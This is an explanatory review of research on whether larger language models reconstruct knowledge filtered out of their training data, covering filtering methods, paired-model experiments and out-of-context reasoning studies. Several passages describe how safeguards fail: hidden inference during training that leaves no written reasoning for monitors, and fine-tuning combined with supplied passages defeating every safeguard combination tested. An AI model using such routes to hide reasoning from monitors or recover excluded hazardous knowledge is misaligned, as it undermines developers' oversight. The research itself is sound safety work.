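# Whether larger language models reconstruct knowledge that was filtered out of their training data

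## How knowledge is kept out of a model and how it can come back

Data filtering means removing text on a chosen subject from a language model's training data before training begins. Developers use it mostly for safety. The more common safeguard is to train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but the model still has the knowledge, and a determined user can often extract it with a clever prompt or a little further training. If filtering prevents the model from acquiring the knowledge, there is none to extract.

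Filtering may not keep knowledge out of a model, because the remaining data is related to what was removed. If developers remove every page about one disease but keep the pages on anatomy and nutrition, a capable enough reader might work out from those roughly what the missing pages contained. Language models have become more capable as developers have made them larger, so a filter that works on a small research model might fail on a large commercial one. Finding out whether it does requires experiments that are awkward to run.

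### Pretraining, tokens, parameters and loss

A language model assigns a probability to each token that could come next in a text. A token is a short string of characters that may be a whole common word or a fragment of a rare one. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, has about 1.5 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

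Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. At each position in a huge body of text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody marks which facts in the text matter. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2 as trained "simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of internet text. GPT-2 learned rudimentary translation and question answering as by-products of this training.

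Loss measures how bad a model's prediction was. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that followed, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The average loss over a set of medical articles is only a rough gauge of how much medicine a model has learned, because predicting medical prose is not the same as answering a medical question. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Data Filtering* that loss may not reflect performance on real tasks.

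Loss falls predictably as models grow. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes this with power laws in computing power, amount of data and number of parameters, which are steady enough that researchers can predict a large model's performance from small ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that larger models are also more sample-efficient, meaning they need fewer training tokens to reach a given loss. This matters for filtering because a larger model learns more from each page, including pages the filter missed.

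### Filtering documents and filtering tokens

The forget domain is the subject that a filter should keep out, and the retain domain is everything the model should still learn. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) made medicine the forget domain and tried to keep biology intact. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because models of the size they could train show too little dangerous capability to measure. Biology in their experiment is adjacent data, which is permitted text close in subject to the forget domain. Adjacent data is often what a developer most wants to keep, but it is also the text from which a model is most likely to reconstruct the excluded subject.

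A document-level filter scores each document and removes it entirely if the score passes a threshold. To save computation, developers may run a keyword search before the classifier, as *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did for biology. A lower threshold catches more forget-domain text but also removes more harmless text. No threshold can separate subjects within a document, such as a sentence on cholera in a news story about a flood.

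A token-level filter scores each token in its context, so "virus" counts as medical in an article on influenza but not in one on computer security. Rathi and Radford tried two versions. With loss masking, the model still processes the medical tokens as context for what follows but is not trained to predict them. Removal also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. Masking keeps the text coherent, but the model may still form useful internal representations of the medical tokens. Both versions catch medical passages inside documents that a document filter would keep. *DETER* (2026), a study of a related method, predicts that this advantage will matter more as models grow.

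### Five routes back

As a harmless example, suppose a developer removes every document about scurvy from the training data, keeps everything else, and then asks the model what is wrong with a sailor whose gums bleed after three months of ship's biscuit and salt meat. The answer is a lack of vitamin C, and the model could reach that answer in five ways.

The simplest way for filtered knowledge to come back is through text the filter missed. For example, a digitised ship's log may describe the symptoms of scurvy and its cure by lemon juice without using the word "scurvy". The filter lets the log through and the model trains on it, so the model can learn the cure without inferring it.

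A model could also infer the missing knowledge during training, without such a slip. Biochemistry texts state that the body uses vitamin C to make sound collagen. Anatomy texts state that gums and blood vessels depend on collagen, and food tables show almost no vitamin C in biscuit or salt meat. No document connects these facts, yet training might set the parameters so that the model gives the right answer at once. Researchers use the term "out-of-context reasoning" for drawing a conclusion from facts that appeared in training but not in the prompt.

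The model might instead combine the facts later, by reasoning at the time of use. Its parameters then hold only the separate facts, and it writes out the steps from diet to vitamin to collagen to gums before it answers. Unlike inference during training, this leaves written steps that people can inspect. Rathi and Radford argue that a model which must reason at length about a forget domain gives monitoring software far more to detect. Reconstruction means gaining excluded knowledge from permitted material, either by inference during training or by reasoning at the time of use.

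A user can also paste an encyclopaedia entry on scurvy into the prompt, or a search tool can fetch one. The model can then use the entry without any change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning. Filtering the training data does not remove text supplied after training.

Finally, someone with access to the parameters can fine-tune the model by training it further on a small chosen dataset, such as a few chapters on deficiency diseases. Open-weight models are the most exposed to this because anyone can download their parameters.

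Each route needs a different remedy. A better classifier catches text that the filter missed, but it does not stop a model from reconstructing the knowledge from adjacent data. To prevent reconstruction, the developer would have to remove some of the adjacent data as well, and the model would lose some knowledge in the retain domain. Neither measure helps if the model can look up the information with a search tool. Developers therefore need to know which route a model has taken, and they cannot tell from its answer alone.

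### The trouble with missed text

If the filtered model does name vitamin C, it may have inferred the fact, or it may have learned it from three documents that the filter missed among hundreds of millions. The answer alone doesn't show which happened. Searching the training data is of limited help, because a search that could reliably find those documents would have made a better filter. Finding that larger models do better doesn't settle the question by itself either, because they may be better at inference but also learn more from a handful of examples.

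In an early example, GPT-2's developers removed non-English web pages from its training text, then tested the model on translation. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues) describes the French-to-English result as surprising. The model scored 11.5 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. That was far below the 33.5 of the best system trained without translated examples, but it beat several earlier systems trained that way. From English into French, GPT-2 scored only 5, slightly worse than replacing each word using a dictionary.

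The model learned some French from text that its makers' filter had missed, rather than reconstructing the language without it. A language detector found about 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes of training text, or one part in 4,000. Much of it was inside English pages, where it could serve as a small translation example, as when a writer quotes a French saying and adds the English in brackets, or a news report gives a politician's words in both languages. The model translated better into English than into French, which Radford and colleagues credit to its strong command of English. This suggests that a model can combine the little filtered material that remains with knowledge that was never filtered out.

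Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, searched several supposedly English training sets, including an open copy of GPT-2's, and estimated that each contained between 300,000 and 406 million foreign tokens. Even the larger amounts were less than 1% of the text, within the error rate of good language classifiers. They then tested what predicts a model's skill at labelling parts of speech in a foreign language. If models inferred this skill from English, the language's similarity to English should be the best predictor. For RoBERTa, an English model of GPT-2's generation, the amount of stray text in the language was a better predictor, with rank correlations of 0.59 and 0.67 at two model sizes, against 0.26 and 0.30 for similarity. But for the older model BERT, the two factors predicted skill about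 equally well, which Blevins and Zettlemoyer attribute to the way it splits foreign text into tokens.

A follow-up at Google shows how stubborn the ambiguity is. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on equal amounts of text, with and without the non-English part. They tested translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, with no examples in the prompt:

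| Model size | BLEU, full text | BLEU, non-English text removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 12.5 | 1.1 | 11.4 |
| 8 billion | 24.0 | 17.3 | 6.7 |

The small model lost nearly all of its ability and the larger one kept most of it, as we would expect if larger models reconstruct filtered knowledge. Briakou and colleagues offer two explanations but cannot choose between them. The larger model may have made better use of foreign text that the language detector missed, or of similarities between languages that share an alphabet. The ability survived only in languages written in Latin script, which fits the second explanation. It could also fit the first, because fragments in Latin script are arguably the easiest to mistake for English.

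Shilov and colleagues measured how strongly text missed by a filter can affect a model on its own. They used a 64-million-parameter model and a set of children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to be filtered out. Because they had made the Spanish versions themselves, they knew where every Spanish story was and could hide a chosen share from the filter. Loss on Spanish dropped quickly once even a few stories got through, though 1% of the Spanish was still about seven million tokens, much more than three documents on a disease. For larger models, they argue from research on data poisoning, the planting of malicious documents in training data. In that research, the number of documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow, so a filter would have to become more accurate just to give the same protection. This argument extrapolates from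 planted triggers to facts about medicine.

### Paired models

To begin separating the routes, researchers train two models with the same size, settings and training budget, one on the full text and one on the filtered text. They then ask both models the same questions closed-book, meaning that the prompt contains no passage with the answer. The difference in forget-domain performance is the forget gap.

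In EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* study, O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. Filtering had shortened the text, so the filtered models went through theirs slightly more than once to reach that total. Otherwise, a lower score could have come from less training. Because only the data differed, the researchers can attribute the gap in scores to the filter, as a summary of the study notes.

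Comparing a filtered model with its unfiltered twin requires three checks. The two should score about the same on the retain domain, or the filter may have produced a worse model overall. The unfiltered twin must also know the filtered subject. Rathi and Radford found their smaller models too weak on medical exam questions to compare. Finally, the questions must be hard to guess. O'Brien and colleagues scored 46% on a widely used four-option biology test by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore set aside the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

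To test the effect of size, researchers train a filtered and an unfiltered model at each of several scales. If larger models recover more of what the filter took out, the gap between the two should narrow as size increases. Rathi and Radford made this comparison from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the gap as a compute slowdown, which is how many times less computation an unfiltered model needs to match the filtered one. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) covers seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) covers 8 million to 3 billion.

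A closed-book test before any fine-tuning rules out supplied material and further training as sources of the knowledge. Comparing answers with and without written reasoning gives some measure of how much the model works out at the time of use. The knowledge could also come from text the filter missed or from inference during training. If the filtered model fails a test that its unfiltered twin passes, neither of these two routes has restored the knowledge in a form the test can detect. Success is harder to interpret because either route could be responsible.

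A further test is to train a third model with the adjacent data removed as well. Shilov and colleagues did this with 254-million-parameter models trained on Wikipedia. Their weak filter removed only the articles labelled biology. The strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science, and it left the model with a higher loss on biology. The weakly filtered model may have inferred some biology from the chemistry and medicine articles, or it may have been trained on biology directly, since each article carried a single label and one labelled medicine could contain whole paragraphs of biology. Shilov and colleagues expected such overlap. To distinguish inference from direct exposure, experimenters need training text in which no sentence states the fact. In practice, they have to write the text themselves or choose a subject narrow enough to check exhaustively.

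## Three views on what happens as models grow

Filtering training data can keep a small model ignorant of a subject, but researchers disagree about what happens as models grow. On the inference view, a larger model works out more of what was removed, so filtering becomes less effective. On the exposure view, a model has to read specific facts to know them, and a larger filtered model falls further behind an unfiltered model of the same size. On the context view, a filtered model may well stay ignorant at any size, but a user can put the missing text in the prompt, so filtering protects less than it seems to. The inference and exposure views lead to opposite predictions about closed-book tests, and the context view is compatible with either.

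### The inference view

Treutlein and colleagues (2024) start *Connecting the Dots* from the worry that a model could infer a hazardous fact even after its developer has deleted every statement of it from the training data. Evidence for the fact might survive in other documents, such as descriptions of standard laboratory protocols. The model might put this evidence together during training, without any written reasoning for its developers to notice.

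Treutlein and colleagues study an inductive form of out-of-context reasoning, in which a model has to combine evidence from many documents that each reveal little. In the scurvy example, the model might train on thousands of provisioning lists and crew records that never name the disease but show crews falling ill a few months after the fruit runs out. A model that has connected fruit with health will predict the next crew record better than one that hasn't, so training on next-token prediction pushes the parameters towards that connection. On the inference view, larger models generalise better and therefore need fewer such hints.

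Filters are also poorly suited to catching hints. Rathi and Radford wanted to remove text that makes a model better at medicine, and as a proxy they trained their classifier to find text that contains medical knowledge. They acknowledge that some text improves a model on the forget domain without containing any forget-domain knowledge. A developer also could not remove the model's ability to infer, because the model needs that ability for everything else.

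Inferences with several steps should improve especially fast. In a toy calculation with invented probabilities, a model needs five steps to get from a sailor's diet to the diagnosis. Each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, so the whole inference succeeds with probability *p*⁵. The table adds an inference of twenty steps for comparison.

| Probability that each link holds | Five links succeed | Twenty links succeed |
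|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8% | less than 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 12% |
| 0.97 | 86% | 54% |

When *p* rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the chance of completing the five-link inference rises more than sevenfold. The twenty-link inference remains unlikely until *p* is higher, then quickly becomes likely, so tests on weak models would give little warning of it. Real inferences are more complicated, because errors in related links tend to occur together and a model may have several ways to infer the same fact.

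If the inference view is right, a filtered model's closed-book score should catch up with that of an otherwise identical unfiltered model as both grow. Facts with many clues left in the training data should be recoverable at smaller model sizes than facts with few. Removing adjacent data as well should lower forget-domain scores more in large models than in small ones, since large models would use that data more.

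Treutlein and colleagues found that GPT-4 did better than the older GPT-3.5 on their tasks, but they thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that matter for safety. Models have improved a great deal since then.

### The exposure view

On the exposure view, much of what developers want to exclude consists of specific facts that few documents state and that nothing else implies. For example, a model may infer the role of vitamin C from biochemistry, but it has to read somewhere that James Lind tested oranges and lemons on sick sailors aboard HMS *Salisbury* in 1747.

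O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI propose a version of this to explain why filtering biology out of the training data made their models harder to attack, when other researchers who filtered out toxic text sometimes ended up with models that were easier to attack. In their account, toxicity is a propensity, which a model can show without knowing anything precise. Scientific knowledge is precise, and they suspect it comes from only a small subset of the training documents. Without those documents, the model would have little else to learn it from.

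Suppose that one of the five links in the toy calculation is an arbitrary fact that the model must guess, with a 5% chance of being right. Improving each of the other four links from 60% to 97% then raises the chance that the whole inference succeeds from 0.6% to only 4%.

The unfiltered model also grows, and its training data includes the documents that were filtered out. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* speculates that a small model lowers its loss on, say, virology papers mostly by learning general features of language, which it can pick up from any text. On this account, as models and datasets grow, more of the improvement comes from learning virology itself, and a filtered model misses that part because it has no virology to learn from.

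Rathi and Radford describe the same pattern using scaling exponents. Suppose the unfiltered model's loss on the forget domain falls in proportion to *C*^(−*b*), where *C* is training compute, and the filtered model's loss falls in proportion to *C*^(−*c*). They interpret their results as showing that filtering reduces the exponent, so *c* is less than *b*. Setting the two losses equal gives a compute slowdown proportional to *C*^(1−*c*/*b*). If filtering halved the exponent, increasing compute 100-fold would make the slowdown 10 times larger, though the filtered model would still improve.

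If the exposure view is right, the forget gap should widen as models grow, and a filter should mostly affect the facts whose documents it removes. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports both patterns for viral proteins. Removing some viral families from the training data had little effect on the models' performance on the remaining families, which suggests the models learn each family from its own data.

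A widening gap between filtered and unfiltered models is weaker evidence when it starts from models too small to know the subject. At that size both models are guessing and score about the same, so a gap has to open as soon as the unfiltered one learns anything. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* measured the trend up to 5 billion parameters and cautions that it may not hold for the largest commercial models.

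### The context view

Filtering changes what a model learns in training but leaves its general reading ability intact, and that ability tends to improve as models grow. A larger filtered model should therefore make better use of a passage on the excluded subject, even if it knows nothing about the subject without one. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did badly on closed-book questions but could answer when the prompt contained the relevant passage.

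O'Brien and colleagues conclude that developers should treat filtering as one layer of protection among several. Safety engineers call this defence in depth, or the Swiss cheese model, in which every slice has holes but the holes seldom line up. A filter withstands much more fine-tuning than the usual safeguards, which developers add after training. Some of those safeguards can stop a model from using a harmful passage in its prompt, which a filter can't do. But none of the combinations that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

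O'Brien and colleagues also raise an objection to this concern. If a search tool can find the passage, the user could find and read it without the model. This is less reassuring if the model can do more than repeat the passage. A more capable model might explain it to a novice or apply it to a case that the passage doesn't cover.

This weakness of filtering can be useful to a company that runs its model on its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could connect a filtered model to a library of sensitive material for trusted users and give everyone else the model alone.

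If the context view is right, a filtered model may trail an unfiltered one on closed-book tests however large it gets. On open-book tests, the gap should be small and should shrink further with size. Finding that filtered models lack the background they need to understand the passages provided would be evidence against this view.

### The U-shaped conjecture

Rathi and Radford's results favour the exposure view up to 1.8 billion parameters, but they conjecture that scaling might be U-shaped. A filtered model's forget-domain performance, as a fraction of its unfiltered twin's, would fall at first as the models grew and filtering became more effective, then rise again once the models became very capable.

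They give two possible reasons for the climb. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that get past the filter, or from a few examples that a search tool puts in its prompt. Neither is inference from adjacent data, so the curve could turn upwards even if the inference view is wrong.

Inference could produce the same pattern. In the toy calculation, the twenty-link inference succeeds only about 1% of the time when *p* is 0.8. A researcher whose largest model had reached that level would see the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models widen, with almost no sign of reconstruction.

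The conjecture is hard to refute, because the low point could always lie beyond the largest pair of models anyone has trained. Rathi and Radford call for scaling studies above 7 billion parameters. They would keep filtering even if the curve turned upwards, because the model's written reasoning would still help monitoring software.

### Three meanings of "leakier"

People who say that data filtering becomes less effective as models grow may mean any of three things, and the same results can support one and contradict another.

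The claim that larger models reconstruct filtered knowledge may mean one of three things. The first is that the filtered model's own score on the forget domain rises with size. This matters most for misuse, because users work only with the filtered model. The second is that the forget gap shrinks, so filtering makes less difference than it did at a smaller size. The third is that the filtered model gets a larger share of the gain from size. This share is the rise in the filtered model's score divided by the rise in the unfiltered model's score over the same increase in size. As long as the unfiltered model is improving, the gap shrinks only when the share exceeds 100%.

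An invented example shows how the three can diverge:

| Model size | Unfiltered score | Filtered score | Forget gap | Share of the latest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30 | 27 | 3 | – |
| Medium | 50 | 31 | 19 | 20% |
| Large | 70 | 43 | 27 | 60% |
| Very large | 80 | 61 | 19 | 180% |

The filtered model's score rises at every step, so the filter leaks more in absolute terms. The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models widens until the last step. The share starts rising one step earlier, which makes it a useful early sign of a U-shaped curve. However, a jump in the share needs careful interpretation near a test's maximum score, where it can occur simply because the unfiltered model has little left to gain.

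The protein study shows the same divergence in real data. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids much as text models learn from sentences. In one test, they predicted the effects of mutations and were scored by rank correlation with laboratory measurements, on a scale from −1 to 1. Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the score on viral proteins by 0.196 for the unfiltered model and 0.071 for the filtered model, so the gap between them widened by 0.125. The filtered model's gain on viral proteins was 36% of the unfiltered model's, with a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 60%, compared with 99% on non-viral proteins.

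Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measure how much data a model needs to regain a skill that its developers withheld, which people might also call leakiness. In their experiments, with models of up to 7 billion parameters, better models had a larger deficit on the withheld skill but needed less data to regain it. Filtering could therefore cause a larger deficit in a better model and still be easier to undo. However, the larger protein models needed more data to recover, so the effect of size on relearning remains unsettled.

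### Where the disagreement lies

The dispute depends on five factual questions. The most basic is whether models can infer facts that no document states, because the inference view is wrong if they can't.

A positive answer would still leave open whether the same thing happens with real filters and training data. Treutlein and colleagues built datasets in which every document was relevant to the hidden fact. They note that ordinary pretraining text contains many irrelevant documents, which could make inference harder, but that its variety might also help. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from benign data that a filter has approved, how much data this would take, and how the answer changes with scale.

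The effect of size is less obvious than the inference view suggests. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) taught models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters made-up facts about made-up things sorted into hidden categories. They checked whether a model would extend a property from one thing to another in the same category. Larger models did this less when the amount of made-up data was held fixed. Sobotka and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise the individual facts so quickly that they need the categories less. But models with more ordinary pretraining beforehand extended the properties more. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so the two effects may counteract each other.

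Much also depends on what kind of knowledge the filter excludes. A model might derive a mechanism, such as the link between collagen and bleeding gums, but not a date or a measured quantity. Many skills draw on both kinds of knowledge. Marosi and Antal showed a 64-million-parameter chess model whole games but gave it no training signal on replies to check, the moves made when the king is under attack. The model still put about half of its probability on moves that left the king in check. When several replies were legal, the one it ranked highest matched the player's actual move 64% of the time, compared with 68% for a fully trained model and 30% by chance. The model had learned a lot from the rest of the games about which moves are good, but much less about the rule that a player must get out of check.

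The remaining question is how much a filtered model can learn from material in its prompt. Finding an answer in a short passage takes little more than careful reading, but it is much harder to learn an unfamiliar subject from a textbook well enough to solve problems the textbook doesn't answer. If large filtered models can do that too, a filter gives little protection against anyone who has the textbook.

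## Inferring an unstated fact from scattered training documents

The inference view assumes that a model can combine hints from separate training documents into a fact that none of them states. To test this, researchers choose a fact, write documents that only hint at it, train a model on them and then ask the model about the fact. Because they wrote the documents, they know that none of them states the fact outright.

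### Induction and deduction

In *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, Evans (2026) says a model reasons out of context when it reaches a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning, and none of that reasoning appears in the prompt or the model's written output. The reasoning may be deductive. For example, a model asked who won the literature Nobel in the year Taylor Swift was born might immediately name Camilo José Cela. Swift was born in 1989 and Cela won that year, so the model has presumably joined the two facts internally. The reasoning may also be inductive, as in the example of the provisioning lists and crew records.

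*Connecting the Dots* formally defines the inductive kind. Let *z* be a hidden fact, one of a set of possibilities. A function *T* generates training documents from *z*, and another function *E* uses *z* to generate test questions in a different form. Researchers train the model on documents from *T*(*z*), then ask it questions from *E*(*z*) with none of the documents in the prompt. The model can do well only if it has learned *z* from its training, though it may also need knowledge from pretraining, such as the fact that Paris is in France.

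For a filtered model, *z* would be the excluded fact, *T*(*z*) the permitted text that contains evidence of it, and *E*(*z*) a closed-book test. Researchers choose *T* in an experiment, but nobody knows what *T* is for a real filtered corpus, or whether the permitted text contains enough information to determine *z*.

### The hidden-city experiment

In 2024 Treutlein and colleagues gave code names such as City 50337 to Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on 25,225 short statements, 5,045 for each city. Every statement gave the distance or compass direction between a code-named city and a known one, for example that City 50337 is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. They repeated the training ten times with new code names, wording and document order, and trained each model on its statements only once.

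Identifying a hidden city requires more than one distance. The places 16,900 kilometres from Sydney form a circle that passes close to both Paris and London. The distance from a second known city narrows the candidates to two points, and a third distance usually identifies the city. The researchers chose known cities at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one, so a model could not identify City 50337 from its closeness to a city such as London. They also added noise to the distances so that they would not exactly match figures the model had memorised in pretraining.

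With no statements in the prompt and no written reasoning, the models named the hidden city correctly 56% of the time on average. They could also pick the right country and city from lists that included similar wrong answers, such as the capitals of neighbouring countries. When asked what people eat in the hidden city, with dishes from neighbouring countries as alternatives, the models gave the right dish an average probability of 57%. No training document had mentioned food, so the models had to infer the country from the distances and then the dish from the country.

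These scores have to be compared with a guessing rate, because a model asked to name an unknown city may answer "Paris" without having learned anything. For most tests, Treutlein and colleagues estimated this rate by shuffling the prompts, measuring how often the model gave the correct answer for one code name when asked about a different one. The model before fine-tuning is a poor baseline because it often refuses to answer. A model that has learned the possible answers, but not which code name each belongs to, scores no better on the real prompts than on the shuffled ones. The fine-tuned models consistently beat the baseline on questions about the cities.

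### Coins, functions and parity

Geography might be a special case, because models have read so much about where cities are. Treutlein and colleagues therefore built four more tasks:

| Task | What one document shows | What the model must infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Tosses of a named coin | The coin's bias | Low accuracy, though the probabilities it gave separated a bias of 0.7 from 0.8 in 22 of 24 models |
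| Functions | One input and output of a function with a code name | The formula | Correct definitions for most simple functions, weaker on those that both multiply and add |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions are in use | Poor, but above the baseline |
| Parity | Whether a sum of hidden zeros and ones is odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% average probability on the right value |

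The coin task shows that a model can pool many observations. It takes at least 122 tosses to tell, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time, so the model could not have learned the answer from a handful of documents.

The function task tests whether a model can infer something it has probably never seen described. Simple formulas such as *x* + 14 might have appeared in pretraining alongside examples of their inputs and outputs, so Treutlein and colleagues tried addition and subtraction with random constants of up to 1,000. The models still did well on functions such as *x* + 883. They were much weaker at applying one function to the output of another when they had inferred the two separately, beating the baseline by only 6%.

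In the mixture task, the hidden functions had no code names. A name gives a model a label to associate with what it learns, and it also reveals that there is something to learn. The documents left in a filtered corpus may not share a name for what the filter removed, so this task is arguably the closest of the five to real filtering. It was also one of the tasks on which the models did worst. Their answers reflected some information about the hidden functions, but they seldom identified the pair reliably, and small changes in the prompt affected the result.

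### Whether the inference happens during training

A model might memorise the distances during training and infer the hidden city only when someone asks about it. To test this, Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 relevant documents in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of training on them, again without allowing written reasoning. The model did worse on every task, and it essentially failed on cities, coins and parity. Increasing the number of documents from 10 to 200 made little difference.

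A model that cannot work out the city when the distances are in its prompt is unlikely to do so from memory. The inference therefore probably took place during training, as the parameters adjusted to fit thousands of distances. Evans describes this as the model learning to compress its data. Storing a city's two coordinates, which predict all 5,045 statements about it, takes much less space than storing each distance separately.

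The comparison does not show that training is generally a better way to learn than reading a prompt. Treutlein and colleagues chose tasks that would demonstrate out-of-context reasoning and made no special effort to improve the prompts. They also fine-tuned on many more examples than would fit in GPT-3.5's prompt. With the documents in the prompt, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

### Joining two stated facts

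The inference from ship's biscuit to bleeding gums is deductive. Each step appears in some document, and the model has to combine them. Early experiments suggested that models were very bad at this unless they could write out the steps.

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, invented people with names like ReverentDawn and gave them birth years from 1991 to 2010. They fine-tuned models on pairs of statements, one giving a person's birth year and the other saying that a second person was born in the same year, then asked when the second person was born. Guessing among the 20 years would score 5%. LLaMA2-13B-Chat, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters, scored 5% when the two statements were in separate training documents and 6% when they were side by side. It scored 100% when both statements were in the prompt.

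The researchers trained the model until it could answer more than 90% of direct questions about the statements, so it had not simply failed to learn them. Adding worked examples of the inference to the training data made no significant difference. Training the model to write out the relevant facts before answering helped it compare two people's birth years, but did not help when it first had to recall who shared a birth year with whom. Hu and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies largely in retrieving relations from memory.

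Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ran a similar test on four models, including GPT-4o, and gave them more help. They made up 693 trios of a person, the person's spouse and the spouse's birthplace, and trained the models on the two facts in each trio separately. For 450 trios, the training data also included a two-step question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", and its answer, so that the models could learn the task. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts. When asked two-step questions about these, all four models did well if they could write out the intermediate step, but no better than chance if they had to answer immediately.

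The models succeeded when only one of the two facts was new. After Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the fact that a fictional Kevin's favourite programming language was Python, it could often identify the creator of Kevin's favourite language. The fine-tuning data never mentioned Python's creator, which the model had learned in pretraining. The models also succeeded when both new facts appeared in the same training document. This conflicts with what Hu and colleagues found when they put facts side by side. The two teams used different models and training data, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

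Experiments on much smaller models suggest why a model can learn two facts and still fail to combine them. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer model from scratch on made-up facts and some of the two-step conclusions that followed from them. The model could draw a new two-step conclusion if the second fact had already served as the second step in a training example, but it always failed if that fact had appeared only on its own, however long training continued.

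A language model processes its input through successive layers. Zhang and colleagues found that the lower layers correctly worked out the intermediate item, for example that Russ's spouse is Hay. The upper layers then had to look up Hay's birthplace, but they had never learned to do so, because when a question asks directly about Hay's birthplace, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only have to output it. When the researchers reused the same parameters for the lower and upper layers, so that the second step could draw on whatever the first step could, the model succeeded on the combinations it had previously failed.

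This implies that a filtered model may fail to infer a missing fact even when its training data contains all the links. It may have learned that weak collagen makes gums bleed, but only as a statement about collagen, and be unable to use that fact when it reaches collagen by reasoning from diet. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports, however, that training can teach this skill, but only with a lot of data. Writing out the reasoning also overcomes much of the limitation, as *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) found for conclusions that follow by chaining facts from training.

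### Whether larger models do it better

Treutlein and colleagues ran four of their five tasks on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, leaving out the functions task because of the cost. GPT-4 did better on all four. On the cities task, part of the improvement came from learning the training data better, since GPT-4's average error in predicting distances was about 180 kilometres, compared with 280 for GPT-3.5. On the other three tasks, GPT-4 was no better at predicting new examples of the kind it had trained on, but it still answered more questions about the hidden fact correctly, which suggests that it was better at inference itself. But the two models may differ in architecture and in how OpenAI fine-tunes them, as well as in size, and Treutlein and colleagues call for a study of several sizes within one model family.

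In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) compared GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on a related skill, abduction, which means inferring the most likely explanation of an observation. They fine-tuned both models on descriptions of three fictional chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no examples of this behaviour. They then put sample replies in the prompt, as if the model had written them, and asked the model for its name.

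GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time after one or more German replies, but it also did so 49% of the time with no replies, which makes the result less impressive. It failed to identify Albatross or Axolotl, and GPT-4o mini identified none of the three. In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in stages to use more words beginning with vowels. A version that had first been trained on the chatbot descriptions got as far in four stages as one without that training did in seven. GPT-4o mini showed no such benefit. Imran and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to size, but success with one chatbot out of three and a comparison of only two models are little evidence for a trend.

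Both comparisons therefore favour the larger or newer model, but neither can show how the ability changes with model size. The field is still small, with only four papers listed under inductive out-of-context reasoning in Evans's reading list from March 2026. Sobotka and colleagues did test a range of sizes in their study of made-up categories, a broader test of generalisation, and the larger models did worse on equal data.

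More researchers have measured the effect of size on deduction. Imran and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which accuracy rose with the logarithm of the parameter count, so each tenfold increase in size added roughly the same number of points. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) found a more complicated relationship in a larger experiment, reported in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*. They trained models of many sizes from scratch on networks of facts, such as who is whose father, and tested them on facts that the training data implied but did not state, such as who is whose grandfather. One network came from a real database, with 14,505 entities and 310,116 facts.

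The larger models always fitted the training facts better. On the unstated facts, performance improved with size up to a point, but with long enough training the largest models overfitted and did worse. Stopping their training earlier let them match the best score but not beat it. The best size grew in proportion to a measure of how hard the network of facts was to search. A model of that size could handle at most about 0.008 bits of this search complexity per parameter, far less than it could memorise. Wang, Tan and colleagues deliberately pushed the training to extremes, so commercial models, which see most of their text only a few times, may not overfit in the same way.

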